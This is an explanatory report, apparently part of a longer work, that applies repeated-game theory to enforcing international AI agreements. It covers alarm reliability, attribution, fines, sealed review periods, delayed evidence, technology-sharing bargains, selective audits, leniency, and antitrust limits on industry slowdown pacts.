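A single yes-or-no alarm cannot meet the condition. If each of two countries can either comply or violate, Wolitzky's version of the condition requires at least three possible signals, such as no alarm, an alarm pointing to Country 1 and an alarm pointing to Country 2. Fines can still work if alarms sometimes point to the wrong country. Suppose that when both countries comply, alarms occur in 5% of months and point to each country equally often. When one violates, alarms occur in 30% of months, and a third of them point to the innocent country. A fine of 5 still deters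 violations, and honest countries still lose nothing on average. But the required fine grows as attribution becomes less reliable, and if an alarm were as likely to point to the innocent country as to the violator, no fine would deter violations.

Countries could also compensate each other without money. After an alarm about Country 1, Country 2 might be allowed to exceed the compute cap for a few months. This would be wasteful in the running example, because together the two countries would get less than 1.5 per month instead of 2. The theorem does not require money, since very patient players need only small shifts in their future payoffs to deter each other. But real governments may not be that patient, and a payment wastes less.

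Identifying the violator of an AI agreement is worth the expense, because signs of a violation may not show who is responsible. An unexplained rise in world demand for high-bandwidth memory would suggest that somebody is building an undeclared data centre, but not which member. A register of chip owners could narrow the search to one. Where firms rent computing power abroad, the register would also have to show who uses the chips. Otherwise, members might blame the country that hosts the data centre instead of the country whose firm started the training run.

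Attribution becomes more important as more members join. Suppose each member has its own alarm, again with p at 30% and q at 5%, but any alarm starts a race among all of them. With two members, a violation by one raises the chance of a race from 10% to 34%, a ratio of 3.4. With nine members, it raises the chance from 37% to 54%, and the ratio falls below 1.5. With thirty, at least one false alarm would occur in 79% of months. The same alarms could support a large agreement if each one led to a penalty only for the member it pointed to.

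Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, found a more general limit. Cooperation is impossible if the maximum information that monitoring signals can carry about the players' conduct, divided by the number of players, is much smaller than the discount rate (the rate at which players discount future payoffs). A monitoring system adequate for two governments may therefore be far too weak for an agreement among fifty AI firms unless it collects more evidence as firms join.

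Fines also have drawbacks that these averages don't show. With the weakest test, an honest country would have to pay a fine of 5, equal to five months of the benefits of compliance, in one month out of four. It would get the money back on average, but the bad publicity might bring down its government, and some countries would refuse to join. A country that collects the fine also has a reason to accuse its rival falsely.

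### Getting members to report what they know

So far, every country has seen the same alarm. In practice, each government sees what its own inspectors and intelligence services find, and it can hide or invent evidence. Suppose only Country 2 sees the alarm, and reporting it would start a race in which each country loses 2. Country 2 can avoid that loss by staying silent. It also has no strong reason to report, because if the threat of a race is working, it expects Country 1 to be innocent. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2005), in *Informational Smallness and Private Monitoring in Repeated Games*, point out that players will not want to reveal information that may trigger mutual punishment. Country 1 can foresee this silence and cheat.

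Rewarding the report creates the opposite problem. If Country 1 had to pay Country 2 whenever Country 2 reported an alarm, Country 2 would gain by reporting one every month. To remove both temptations, the agreement has to make Country 2's payoff the same whatever it reports, for example by having Country 1 pay its fine to an outside fund. Neither country would then get the money. With a fine of 2 and false alarms in 5% of months, each honest country would lose 0.1 per month on average, as it did with races.

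The fund could return this money as a fixed monthly payment of 0.1 to each country, regardless of how many alarms it reported. Honest countries would then keep the full benefit of 1, and neither could increase its own payment by lying. But they could secretly agree to report nothing, collect the payments and never pay a fine, so the fund would need some independent check on them.

With a third member, the fine can stay inside the agreement. Country 3 reports on Country 1, and if it reports an alarm, Country 1 pays Country 2. Country 3 neither pays nor receives anything, so it has no financial reason to lie. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) uses this kind of separation to construct equilibria in which players voluntarily tell each other what they have seen. Its leading example is secret price cutting, where each firm sees only its own sales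 and cannot be sure whether a rival's price cut or weak demand caused a fall. McLean and colleagues explain that the result requires the remaining players' evidence to statistically distinguish one player's deviation from another's. In a three-member AI agreement, Country 3's evidence must therefore help it tell whether Country 1 or Country 2 is cheating.

*Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) assumes instead that, given the players' actions, one player's evidence reveals nothing more about what the others saw. Keeping reports honest can then make deterrence inefficient, but players can reduce this loss by withholding their observations and revealing them later. With three or more players who are patient enough, delayed reports can support any outcome that every player prefers to permanent non-cooperation. With two players, delayed reports can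 almost always support a nearly efficient outcome. An AI agreement could use delayed reporting only where the response window is long enough to allow the delay.

Country 3 gains nothing by lying, but it gains nothing by telling the truth either, so it might lie to protect an ally or in return for a bribe. McLean and colleagues examine when players have a positive reason to be honest. Part of their answer is that no single report should have much influence on the outcome. Suppose that five members each interpret the same evidence independently, get it right 90% of the time and decide by majority. One member's lie can change the finding only when the other four split evenly, which happens about 5% of the time. If a race would lower that member's payoff by 2, concealing an alarm would raise its payoff by about 0.1 on average.

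Each member's evidence should also help predict what the group will find. Members can then compare reports and impose a small penalty on any member whose report conflicts with the rest, which is enough when lying gains little. This works best in large groups with overlapping evidence. It would be harder in an agreement between the United States and China, which would begin with only two members, because either one's report could have a large effect.

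Comparing reports also works badly for intelligence from a single source. If an informant in a laboratory tells only one government about a secret run, the other members have nothing to compare with its report. A rule that penalised reports for disagreeing with the majority could then deter the only member that knew the truth from reporting it.

A government may also be honest but unable to reveal its source. Suppose it shares only a summary of its evidence, and the summary gives the wrong answer one time in five. A test with p at 30% and q at 5% then has p at 38% and q at 23%. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.65, and v falls from 0.9 to 0.23. Sharing only a summary to protect a source can therefore remove most of the evidence's value to the other members. A trusted panel that saw the original evidence in confidence could avoid much of this loss.

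The government can also use its secret evidence to request an inspection of the site that the informant named, without explaining why. If inspectors find an undeclared cluster, all members see the same evidence, and nobody has to trust the government that made the request. If the host refuses the inspection and the agreement treats refusal as a violation, members can respond to the refusal. The agreement would have to limit how many inspections each member may request, because members could use them to spy. Inspections also cannot help with violations that leave nothing to inspect.

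## Choosing how long to wait before responding

When the evidence against a country is weak, members can wait and collect more before they respond. Waiting lets the violator keep its gains for longer, so the penalty has to be larger to offset them. But some agreements that would collapse if members responded to every sign of a violation can survive with a slower response. Weak evidence from several months can be strong enough to act on when combined, and a delay gives the evidence time to reach every member before any of them responds.

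### One threat that covers several months

The weakest test in the running example has p at 35% and q at 25%, and its alarms do not show which country caused them. With this test, responding to every alarm harms honest countries, through false alarms, more than the agreement benefits them.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found that a test like this can still work if nobody sees the results for a while. Suppose the monthly reports stay sealed for a review period of t months, and both countries then open them together. If every report shows an alarm, the countries start racing permanently with probability α. They could draw a random number to decide whether this happens. Otherwise they begin a new review.

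Let v be an honest country's average monthly payoff, with later months discounted. A permanent race is worth 0, so

v = (1 − δ^t)b + δ^t(1 − αq^t)v.

The first term is the benefit of complying during the review, and the second is the value of continuing if the countries do not race. A violation in the first month brings in g once, which adds (1 − δ)g to the violator's discounted average. The violation affects the outcome only if all the other months show false alarms, which happens with probability q^(t−1). In that case it raises the chance of a full set of alarms from q to p. The smallest α that deters therefore satisfies

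(1 − δ)g = δ^t(p − q)q^(t−1)αv.

Substituting this into the first equation gives

v = b − [δ/(δ + … + δ^t)]·g/(l − 1).

With t = 1, the bracket equals 1 and the formula is the one for immediate responses. For patient members, the bracket is close to 1/t, so a four-month review cuts the expected loss from false alarms to about a quarter, because members can deter violations in all four months with one threatened race instead of four. A country that violates in two of the months adds more than twice the risk of violating in one, since each extra alarm makes the other more likely to matter.

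| Review period (t) | v for very patient members | Highest monthly discount rate at which the threat deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Fails | None |
| 2 months | 0.375 | 1.8% |
| 3 months | 0.58 | 0.7% |
| 4 months | 0.69 | 0.2% |

The last column falls quickly because α cannot exceed 1. In a four-month review, honest countries see four alarms 0.39% of the time, and a one-month violation raises that only to 0.55%. An increase this small deters only countries that care a great deal about the distant future. At the running example's discount rate of 1%, a two-month review works, but a three-month review would need an α of about 1.4.

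Even the two-month review is a poor choice at that rate, since v is only 0.37. Instead of drawing a random number, the countries could race for a fixed time after two alarms in a row, but the race would have to last about six and a half years to deter equally well. Even if every country were honest, false alarms would trigger such a race after 32 months on average.

### Counting alarms over a longer review

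Members can do better by counting the alarms and racing if the total reaches a cutoff. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, analysed such *review strategies* for an employer who sees an employee's successes and failures but not the effort behind them. The employer pays the agreed wage throughout a review phase and then checks the employee's total performance. If it is good enough, a new review begins; otherwise, both sides pursue only their short-term interests for a set time before starting again. Radner proved that the more patient the two sides are, the closer such strategies can bring them to full efficiency, without any binding contract.

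In the running example, members using the weakest test could set a cutoff instead of requiring an alarm every month. The table below shows the results at a discount rate of 1%, using the highest cutoff that still deters for each review length. A failed review leads to a permanent race with a probability just high enough to deter, which is between 54% and 99%.

| Review period | Alarms needed to fail | Chance that honest countries fail | Chance of failing if one country violates throughout | v |
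|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 6% | 12% | 0.37 |
| 6 months | 4 | 4% | 12% | 0.63 |
| 12 months | 6 | 5% | 21% | 0.70 |
| 24 months | 9 | 12% | 47% | 0.72 |

A test that is useless from month to month can therefore support a reasonably good agreement with yearly reviews. Most of the improvement comes in the first six months, and extending the review period from one year to two adds almost nothing. Waiting helps less when the test is better. With p at 30% and q at 5%, v is 0.90 with immediate responses, and a two-month review raises it only to 0.95.

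These results depend on keeping the reports sealed. If both countries could see the alarms as they occurred, a country with none in the first seven months of a yearly review could violate for the remaining five without risking six alarms. Honest countries would have such a start in 13% of reviews. Radner's employee can see the results and may "coast" after a good start, so the employer would like to end the review early. The employee deters this by threatening to stop cooperating unless the employer pays as agreed. An AI agreement should likewise set its review dates in advance, because otherwise each government would want to hold the review when the record favored it.

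Reviews may also help an agreement with a fixed end date, where the expectation of cheating in the last month can weaken each side's reason to comply in the month before, and so on back to the start. *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981) shows that, when there are enough periods before a known end, cooperation can be an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than a small amount by cheating. This would be somewhat reassuring if governments ignore small gains, but not if cheating in the final months of a pause offered a large one.

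### When the evidence is late anyway

Members do not always have to seal their reports to get this benefit, because evidence that arrives late can have the same effect. Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, modelled a firm that chooses in each period how much effort to put into its product. Buyers learn the quality of past products only after a random delay, and a good product is possible even with low effort. If the firm is patient enough, its best payoff, in the notation used here, is

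v = b − [1/(1 + E)]·g/(l − 1),

where E is the expected discounted wait until the first report of any kind becomes public.

If every report takes exactly one month, E equals δ, and the formula gives the same payoff as a two-month sealed review. The weakest test in the running example would then support cooperation, which it cannot do when its results are immediate. So although a longer detection lag delays the penalty, it can help honest members when alarms are unreliable and the punishment falls on everyone.

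The spread of the delays matters as well as their average. If half of all reports arrive immediately and half arrive two months late, the average delay is still one month. But the first report arrives after only 0.75 months on average, because a quick report about a later month can arrive before a slow one about an earlier month. With very patient members, v falls from 0.375 to about 0.29. An agreement that relies on weak reports should therefore release them on a regular schedule.

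Only the firm can cheat in this model, so the result applies to two rival governments only by analogy. Obara and Bhaskar's 2019 draft omits the formal proofs that no pure-strategy equilibrium does better and that more widely spread delays are worse, though its formula matches Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's when all reports have the same delay.

Delaying information does not help when the information is conclusive. Bhaskar and Obara (2010), in *Dynamic Games with Information Lag*, found that delay often improves efficiency when players observe each other imperfectly, but never when they observe each other perfectly. If inspectors have photographed an undeclared data centre and traced its chips to their owner, waiting for another six months of evidence only gives the owner more time.

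### When the evidence shows who cheated

Pooling helps most when members cannot tell who caused an alarm and can respond only with a race that hurts everyone. If each country has its own alarm, fines can already deter violations without costing honest countries anything on average.

*Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) compares games in which everyone sees each signal immediately with games in which only a mediator sees the signals and can pool them for as long as it likes. If the signals can distinguish one player's cheating from another's, the loss from imperfect evidence shrinks at almost the same rate in both kinds of game as players become more patient. When players choose from a finite set of actions, the loss is roughly proportional to the square root of the discount rate. Cutting the monthly discount rate from 1% to 0.01% would therefore reduce the loss by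 a factor of about ten with or without pooling, apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

Pooling helps so little in these games because it makes the evidence more precise but also requires larger penalties. With the weakest test, monthly fines have to be 5. If members fine a country only after six alarms against it in a year, the fine has to be about 70. Innocent countries would pay much less often, but they would save nothing on average. A government might still prefer rare large fines to frequent small ones, or the reverse.

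Sugaya and Wolitzky's result applies to very patient players. In earlier work, they found specific games in which hiding signals helps a lot when players are less patient. The result therefore does not rule out a large gain from pooling at the discount rates of real governments, but it suggests that members should first spend money on finding out who cheated.

### Waiting until every member has the evidence

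Members may have reason to wait even when the evidence is good. Suppose that Country 2 learns in March of a violation by Country 1, and Country 3 learns of it in June. If Country 2 starts racing in March, Country 3 will see Country 2 violate the agreement but won't know that Country 1 did so first. Country 3 might then punish Country 2 instead of Country 1, and Country 2 might wait to avoid that risk.

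Fudenberg and colleagues solve this problem by having players wait until everyone has probably received the evidence. In the simplest case, everyone knows that all evidence about a given month arrives within five months. The players divide the calendar into six sequences of months, called threads. One thread consists of every January and July, another of every February and August, and so on. A player's action in July depends only on evidence about earlier Januaries and Julys, all of which has arrived by then. Players ignore February's conduct in July and respond to it in August.

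Each thread is then an ordinary repeated game without delays, with rounds six months apart. If evidence takes at most K periods to arrive, there are K + 1 threads, and the discount factor between rounds is δ^(K+1). Players who are patient enough can sustain any payoff with delayed evidence that sufficiently patient players can sustain with immediate evidence, whether the signals are noisy or perfect.

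In the running example, suppose the alarm is the better one, with p at 30% and q at 5%. If both countries see the alarm immediately, the threat of a race can deter violations at any discount rate up to 45% per month. With six threads, the limit falls to 6.4% per month, because that rate compounds to about 45% over six months. At the example's actual rate of 1%, v stays at 0.9 despite the delay.

Players have to know which month each piece of evidence concerns. They could learn this from a dated training log, but not from an informant's account of a run "some time last year."

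#### Evidence that may never arrive

If some evidence never arrives, no waiting period guarantees that everyone has seen it. Fudenberg and colleagues show that two players can still sustain cooperation if evidence is rarely lost and what arrives is almost always correct. The players wait long enough to make late evidence unlikely. Their strategies also ensure that, at regular intervals, each player's best course no longer depends on what the other has seen. Late evidence that arrives after one of these points has no effect. Fudenberg and colleagues do not know whether this result extends to larger groups.

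In the version for larger groups, members can exchange messages, and the evidence can then be noisy as long as it can distinguish one member's cheating from another's. After the waiting period, each member reports what it saw, or that it saw nothing. If the reports contradict each other, or if nobody saw anything, cooperation ends permanently in that thread. This discourages members from inventing evidence, because a false report would probably contradict someone else's.

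This works only if a member that saw nothing can expect another member to have seen something. Suppose two members use separate satellites, and each has an independent 5% chance of missing the evidence. If one sees nothing, the chance that the other also saw nothing is only 5%. But if they also share a data feed that has a 5% chance of failing, that figure rises to 54%. A member that saw nothing would then be tempted to report that everything was in order to preserve the agreement. Members should therefore avoid relying on a single inspection agency or data provider, even a good one.

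The members also have to be able to communicate faster than the evidence arrives, or at least within a known time. Governments can usually do this easily, unless they need months to decide what they may declassify.

An AI agreement could hardly copy the threads literally. Data centres and research teams take too long to start and stop for a country to race every January and July and comply in the months between. The agreement could copy the fixed waiting period, so that evidence about conduct in January has no consequences before July and a member that responds in July does not look like a violator. But it should not ignore evidence that arrives after the waiting period, as the players in these models do. A government might hide a stock of chips for years, and a firm deadline would reward it for hiding them well.

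### Violations that cannot wait

All of these arguments assume that a violation leaves next year's choices and payoffs the same as this year's. This is reasonable for a missed report but wrong for a secret training run, because the violator still has the model when the review ends. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) extends the threads to games in which players' actions change the situation they face. Since the situation may change before the evidence arrives, players have to schedule the threads more carefully. The paper's result covers delayed signals combined with a particular kind of imperfect monitoring. It does not show that members can safely wait when a violation cannot be undone.

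Waiting also uses up the response window. In the worst case, a violation begins just after a review, and members respond t + ℓ months later, where t is the time between reviews and ℓ is the implementation delay. If the response window is w months long, t can be at most w − ℓ. With a three-month implementation delay, the longest safe interval between reviews in Gan's example falls from nine months at the start of the pause to less than three after two years.

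A review that fits within the window may still miss too many violations. The yearly review in the table above has only a 21% chance of catching a country that cheats all year. That would be enough to deter small, repeated violations, but deterring a breakout in the running example takes a one-third chance of a timely response. A review that relies on rare but severe punishment is therefore a poor defence against breakouts.

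Nor does a long review deter a leader who expects to leave office before it ends and does not care what happens afterwards.

These limits suggest that members should respond immediately if a violation could become decisive before the next review and response, or if all members already have conclusive evidence. They should wait if the harm can be undone, the evidence is weak, and a few more months would make it much stronger. If the evidence is strong but only some members have it, they should wait just long enough to share it.

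| Violation or warning sign | When to respond | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training run above the limit, still under way | Immediately | The run may finish within days, and the model remains afterwards |
| Refusal to admit inspectors | Immediately | Everyone can see it, so more evidence would add little |
| Large stock of chips missing from its declared site | Immediately | The chips could already be running a secret project |
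| One member's intelligence about a secret site | After sharing it or inspecting the site, within the response window | Other members might mistake the response for a violation |
| Small gaps in training logs | At the scheduled review | Honest operators also have gaps, and a pattern is more informative than any one of them |
| Doubtful result in a safety test | At the scheduled review, or before the model's release if that comes first | Repeating the test is cheap, but withdrawing a released model may be impossible |

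The same monitoring system can do both. For example, a data centre's sensors could immediately report any run close to the limit and keep all smaller irregularities sealed until the review. Urgent alarms would be rare in any case, so a country that heard none would learn little about its sealed record and could not tell whether that record was clean enough to let it violate safely before the review. The sensors would have to detect large runs reliably, because a large run recorded as a small irregularity would stay sealed until it was too late to respond.

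## Keeping penalties acceptable to honest members

Because false alarms make honest members pay too, a penalty can be too large as well as too small.

### The smallest and largest workable fine

Let G be a violator's total gain and V the value of membership to an honest country, after inspection costs but before any fines. Both cover the same period and are valued as of the date of the sanction. With a 12-month lag and a discount rate of 1% per month, G is the 6.4 calculated earlier. Twelve months of mutual compliance are worth 12.7 on the same date, so V is 10 if inspections cost the country 2.7.

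Let p and q now be the chances that a violator and an honest member have to pay a fine F at the end of that period. Violating raises the expected fine from qF to pF, so the fine deters if (p − q)F is at least G. Joining is worthwhile if qF is no more than V. The fine therefore has to satisfy

G/(p − q) ≤ F ≤ V/q.

Such a fine exists only if the lower limit is no higher than the upper one, which requires

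p/q ≥ 1 + G/V.

In the example, the likelihood ratio must be at least 1.64. If p is 50% and q is 5%, the ratio is 10, and the fine can be between about 14 and 200. A fine of 20 would deter violations and cost an honest country 1 on average, a tenth of what it gains from membership.

With p at 35% and q at 25%, the ratio is 1.4, and no fine can both deter violations and keep honest countries in the agreement. Deterrence would require a fine of at least 64, but an honest country would then expect to pay 16 in fines under an agreement worth only 10 to it. Honest countries would stay only if the fine were no more than 40. A violator would then expect to pay only 4 more than an honest country, which is less than the 6.4 it gains by violating.

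The upper limit applies when members cannot refund the losses from a penalty, as with a trade embargo or a closed laboratory. It does not apply if countries pay fines to one another, as in the earlier example.

A country can also leave after it receives a fine, and this lowers the limit. By leaving, it gives up V in each later 12-month period but also avoids the expected fine qF. It prefers to pay and stay only if

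F ≤ V/(q + e^(rL) − 1).

For the better test, this is about 56 instead of 200. Members can raise this limit by holding deposits in advance.

### Which change helps most

A modest improvement would make some fine work with the weaker test. Raising p from 35% to 41%, cutting q from 25% to 21% or raising V from 10 to 16 would be enough. The table compares larger changes.

| Change to the weaker test | Smallest fine that deters | Largest fine that keeps honest members in |
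|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 40 |
| Raise p from 35% to 50% | 26 | 40 |
| Cut q from 25% to 10% | 26 | 100 |
| Double V from 10 to 20 | 64 | 80 |

Cutting the false alarm rate by 15 percentage points helps more than raising the detection rate by the same amount, because it both strengthens deterrence and makes membership safer. A larger fine cannot help while the test is this weak. With the better test, raising the fine is probably the easiest change, since honest members rarely pay it.

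A 2026 forum post applies the same two conditions to AI regulation. It models a single decision by one developer, which can join and follow the rules, join and cheat, or stay out. The model also includes what a cheating developer spends on hiding. In the model, membership becomes more valuable as coverage rises, where coverage is the share of frontier AI capacity that the agreement includes and can credibly verify.

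With illustrative values of 50% for p, 6% for q and 60% for coverage, the fine can range from 1.02 to 4.67 in the model's units. The post sets it at 1.46, which makes the advantage of following the rules over cheating equal to the advantage of joining over staying out. It then changes each input by half, one at a time.

| Input cut by half | Advantage of following the rules over cheating | Advantage of joining over staying out |
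|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Fine | −0.13 | 0.24 |
| Detection probability | −0.17 | 0.19 |
| False-alarm probability | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Coverage | 0.19 | −0.05 |

Detection matters most here, and false alarms matter little, only because false alarms are already rare. These results therefore cannot be used to rank the options for other agreements.

With this fine, a developer gains from joining only if coverage exceeds 36%. An agreement that started with a few small developers might therefore never grow, even if every developer would gain from a larger one. Signatories could avoid this by agreeing that the rules take effect only once enough developers have joined.

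### Penalties that withdraw a benefit

Members can give each country an extra benefit and take it away after an alarm, instead of imposing a fine. Suppose the benefit is access to advanced chips, worth B. The threat of losing it deters violations if (p − q)B is at least G. An honest country loses it with probability q, so membership is worth V + (1 − q)B on average, which is always more than V. A country that would have joined without the benefit therefore has no reason to stay out because of false alarms.

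Even the weaker test works if the benefit, B, is 64, but somebody has to supply it. Honest members would keep the benefit 75% of the time, so if the supplier gives up as much as the recipient gains, it would lose an average of 48 per honest member. With the better test, a benefit of only 14 is enough, and the average loss falls to 13.5. Sharing technology may be less of a burden than giving money because the supplier can keep using what it shares, although it loses part of its lead.

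Withdrawing a benefit is also easier than collecting a fine, since the supplier only has to stop providing it. The supplier could quickly cut off rented computing power or online access to a model, but it cannot take back chips it has delivered or methods it has taught.

In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine when a leading state would share technology in return for restraint. In their model, two states choose in each period whether to fund AI research. Research may produce a discovery, and any discovery may lead to transformative AI. The first state to develop transformative AI benefits in every later period, and the other loses. Other discoveries are valuable too, especially if only one state has them. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

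Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing. The deal guarantees that the leader reaches transformative AI first, and the laggard gets technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

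#### Why the gap matters

In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind has such a good chance of overtaking the leader that it prefers to race. If the gap is three or more, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries, since it will probably win a race anyway.

Restraint can hold even when the gap is large. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader keeps sharing to stop the laggard's experiments, however far behind the laggard is. But if ordinary discoveries are worth too much, both states race whatever the gap.

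Lowering the stakes of a race can make a deal harder to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the loss from coming second from 4 to 1 per period in their example, the laggard would accept a deal however far behind it was, but the leader would no longer offer one because it has less to fear from a race.

The deal can sometimes survive even if the leader cannot see the laggard's research. The laggard may still comply because it receives older discoveries for free, while secret research would cost money and might cause an accident that revealed it. Compliance is more likely if transformative AI is many periods away.

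If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead share one on a fixed schedule. A run of bad luck may then leave the leader with nothing new to share, and the deal collapses even though nobody has cheated.

Paying the laggard to stop its research can fail where sharing technology would work. If the leader pays but doesn't share technology, the gap between them widens and the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens. The leader may eventually be able to stop paying without restarting the race. A laggard that foresees this resumes its research earlier, and the leader foresees that too, so the deal can fail from the start. In the model, this happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far away, but under other conditions payment works and technology sharing doesn't.

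#### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 includes a similar exchange. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Many of those countries objected that they would get nothing in return, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager argue that the technology gap between the superpowers and these countries was moderate, with several close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but most far enough away to accept civilian help instead.

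Swango, a critic whom Stafford and Trager cite, disputes this reading of the treaty, pointing out that the United States was also willing to help some countries outside it. A benefit that non-members can get gives them no reason to join. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, however, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, and Gibbons (2020) found that the prospect of this help persuaded some states to join the NPT.

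Sharing can also bring a violator closer to a breakout. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. An AI agreement could have the same problem if the shared methods also helped a country train a forbidden model. Online access to a finished model would probably be safer to share than the methods used to build it.

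### Auditing selectively

The cost of inspections reduces V, so honest members gain if the agreement can deter violations with fewer audits. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which only one party knows its income and the other can verify it at a cost. In one application, investors audit a firm only if it claims that it cannot pay the full fixed amount it owes them. A firm that pays in full needs no audit, because it gains nothing by overstating its income. The payment without an audit has to be fixed because the firm would otherwise report whatever income made the payment smallest.

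Members of an AI agreement could similarly concentrate their checks on claims that would benefit the claimant if false. If a laboratory reports that a fire destroyed 1,000 chips, inspectors should look at the remains. If it asks to exceed the compute cap for medical research, they should check what it is training. But a country with a secret data centre asks for nothing, so members also need to audit some ordinary reports.

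These audits can be random. Townsend showed that checking a claim with some probability can be better than always checking it, because the threat of an audit may be enough to keep people honest. In the running example, if an audit always revealed the truth, a 10% chance of an audit and a fine of 64 would deter violations. Auditing less often works only for violations that a late penalty can deter. For a breakout, the response window determines how often inspectors have to look.

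Auditing less often and raising fines does not make a poor test workable. Halving the number of audits halves both p and q, so their ratio stays the same. Fewer audits save money, which increases V, but V would be only 12.7 even if audits cost nothing. The required ratio would then be 1.5, still more than the weaker test's 1.4.

#### Rewarding reports that pass an audit

Audits can also help members decide who gets a scarce benefit. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers a principal with one good to give away. Every candidate wants the good, and only that candidate knows how much the principal would gain by choosing them. The principal can check a candidate at a cost but cannot use money to encourage honesty.

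Under the best method, the principal names one candidate as the favourite and sets a threshold. If every other candidate reports a value below the threshold, the favourite gets the good without a check. Otherwise, the principal checks the candidate whose reported value minus checking cost is highest, and gives it the good only if the report is true.

Suppose two laboratories want the only permit for a large safety experiment. The benefit to the coalition from either laboratory's experiment is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and a check costs 8. If Laboratory A is the favourite, the best rule gives it the permit unchecked whenever Laboratory B reports less than 40, which happens 40% of the time. If B reports more, inspectors check whichever laboratory reports the higher value.

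Neither laboratory gains by lying. If B exaggerates enough to win, it fails the check. If B reports less than 40, A gets the permit regardless of its own report. If B reports 40 or more, A faces a check when it claims the higher value.

All else equal, the favourite should be the candidate that is most expensive to check, because this saves money. This rule could be hard to defend in an AI agreement, since it would reward a laboratory for being difficult to inspect. Members could avoid rewarding this by requiring the same access from every applicant.

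Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that checks are perfect and take place before the award. Sometimes members can test a claim only after the laboratory has used its permit, and can then impose only a limited penalty. For such cases, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, found that when there are many candidates, the best rule is to draw the winner at random from a shortlist of everyone above a threshold and some candidates below it. A laboratory above the threshold therefore gains nothing by exaggerating.

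### Leniency and rewards for informants

If a company or military laboratory starts a forbidden run without its government's permission, the government may find out only later. Members can encourage the government to report the run by charging a lower fine, R, if it does so before an alarm.

To make confessing worthwhile, R must be at most pF, the fine a government would expect to pay if it hid the violation. But if R is too low, a government could gain by violating the agreement on purpose and then confessing. To prevent this, R must be at least G + qF, the gain from the violation plus the fine an honest country would expect to pay. With the better test and a full fine of 20, R can be between 7.4 and 10. A suitable R exists whenever the full fine is large enough to deter violations.

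Members could set a lower fine for violators that confess early. After three months, a violator has gained only 1.5, compared with 6.4 after twelve. A confession also shortens the detection lag and removes the need to prove the violation. The violator should still have to stop the run and delete the model, because otherwise it could pay the lower fine and keep its lead.

American antitrust enforcers use leniency to break up cartels. The first member to confess can escape criminal prosecution, so each must worry that another will confess first. An AI agreement could use the same rule against violations that require more than one party, such as a chip supplier and a customer hiding a shipment together.

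Employees may know about a violation their employer wants to hide. Rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission could encourage them to report it, but could also attract false accusations. Suppose rewards raise p in the weaker test from 35% to 50%. If q stays at 25%, a fine between 26 and 40 now works. If false accusations push q above about 30%, no fine works. Members should therefore pay only for information inspectors confirm.

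A reward that grows with the fine can also give an informant a reason to wait while the violation gets bigger. Paying less for information the informant held back would reduce this temptation. Money may not be enough for someone who works on a secret state programme and could go to prison for revealing it, so other members might have to offer asylum to the informant and their family.

### How firms differ from states

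Unlike a state, which can leave a treaty, a firm is bound by the laws of the country where it operates. The government can fine the firm or cancel its licence even if it never agreed to the rules. For a firm, the participation condition therefore determines whether it keeps doing business in that country. If it expects wrongful fines to exceed its profits, it may move abroad or close.

Bankruptcy limits how much a fine can deter. A start-up with assets of 10 loses no more from a fine of 100 than from a fine of 10. Even with the better test, deterring this firm would take a fine of 14, which it could not pay in full. Regulators would have to raise p from 50% to 69% or require the firm to insure against fines.

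For large firms, the legal maximum fine may be the tighter limit. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With p at 50% and q at 5%, a fine of 3% would deter only violations worth less than 1.35% of turnover.

#### When competition law forbids a pact

Firms that agree among themselves to slow AI development may break competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that prosecutors or private plaintiffs could treat such a pact as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the US Sherman Act may prohibit. Existing exemptions for joint research give firms only partial protection.

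On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver that would let AI developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). About a week later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The complaint shows that even public support for a slowdown carries some legal risk, though it does not establish that the companies made an illegal agreement.

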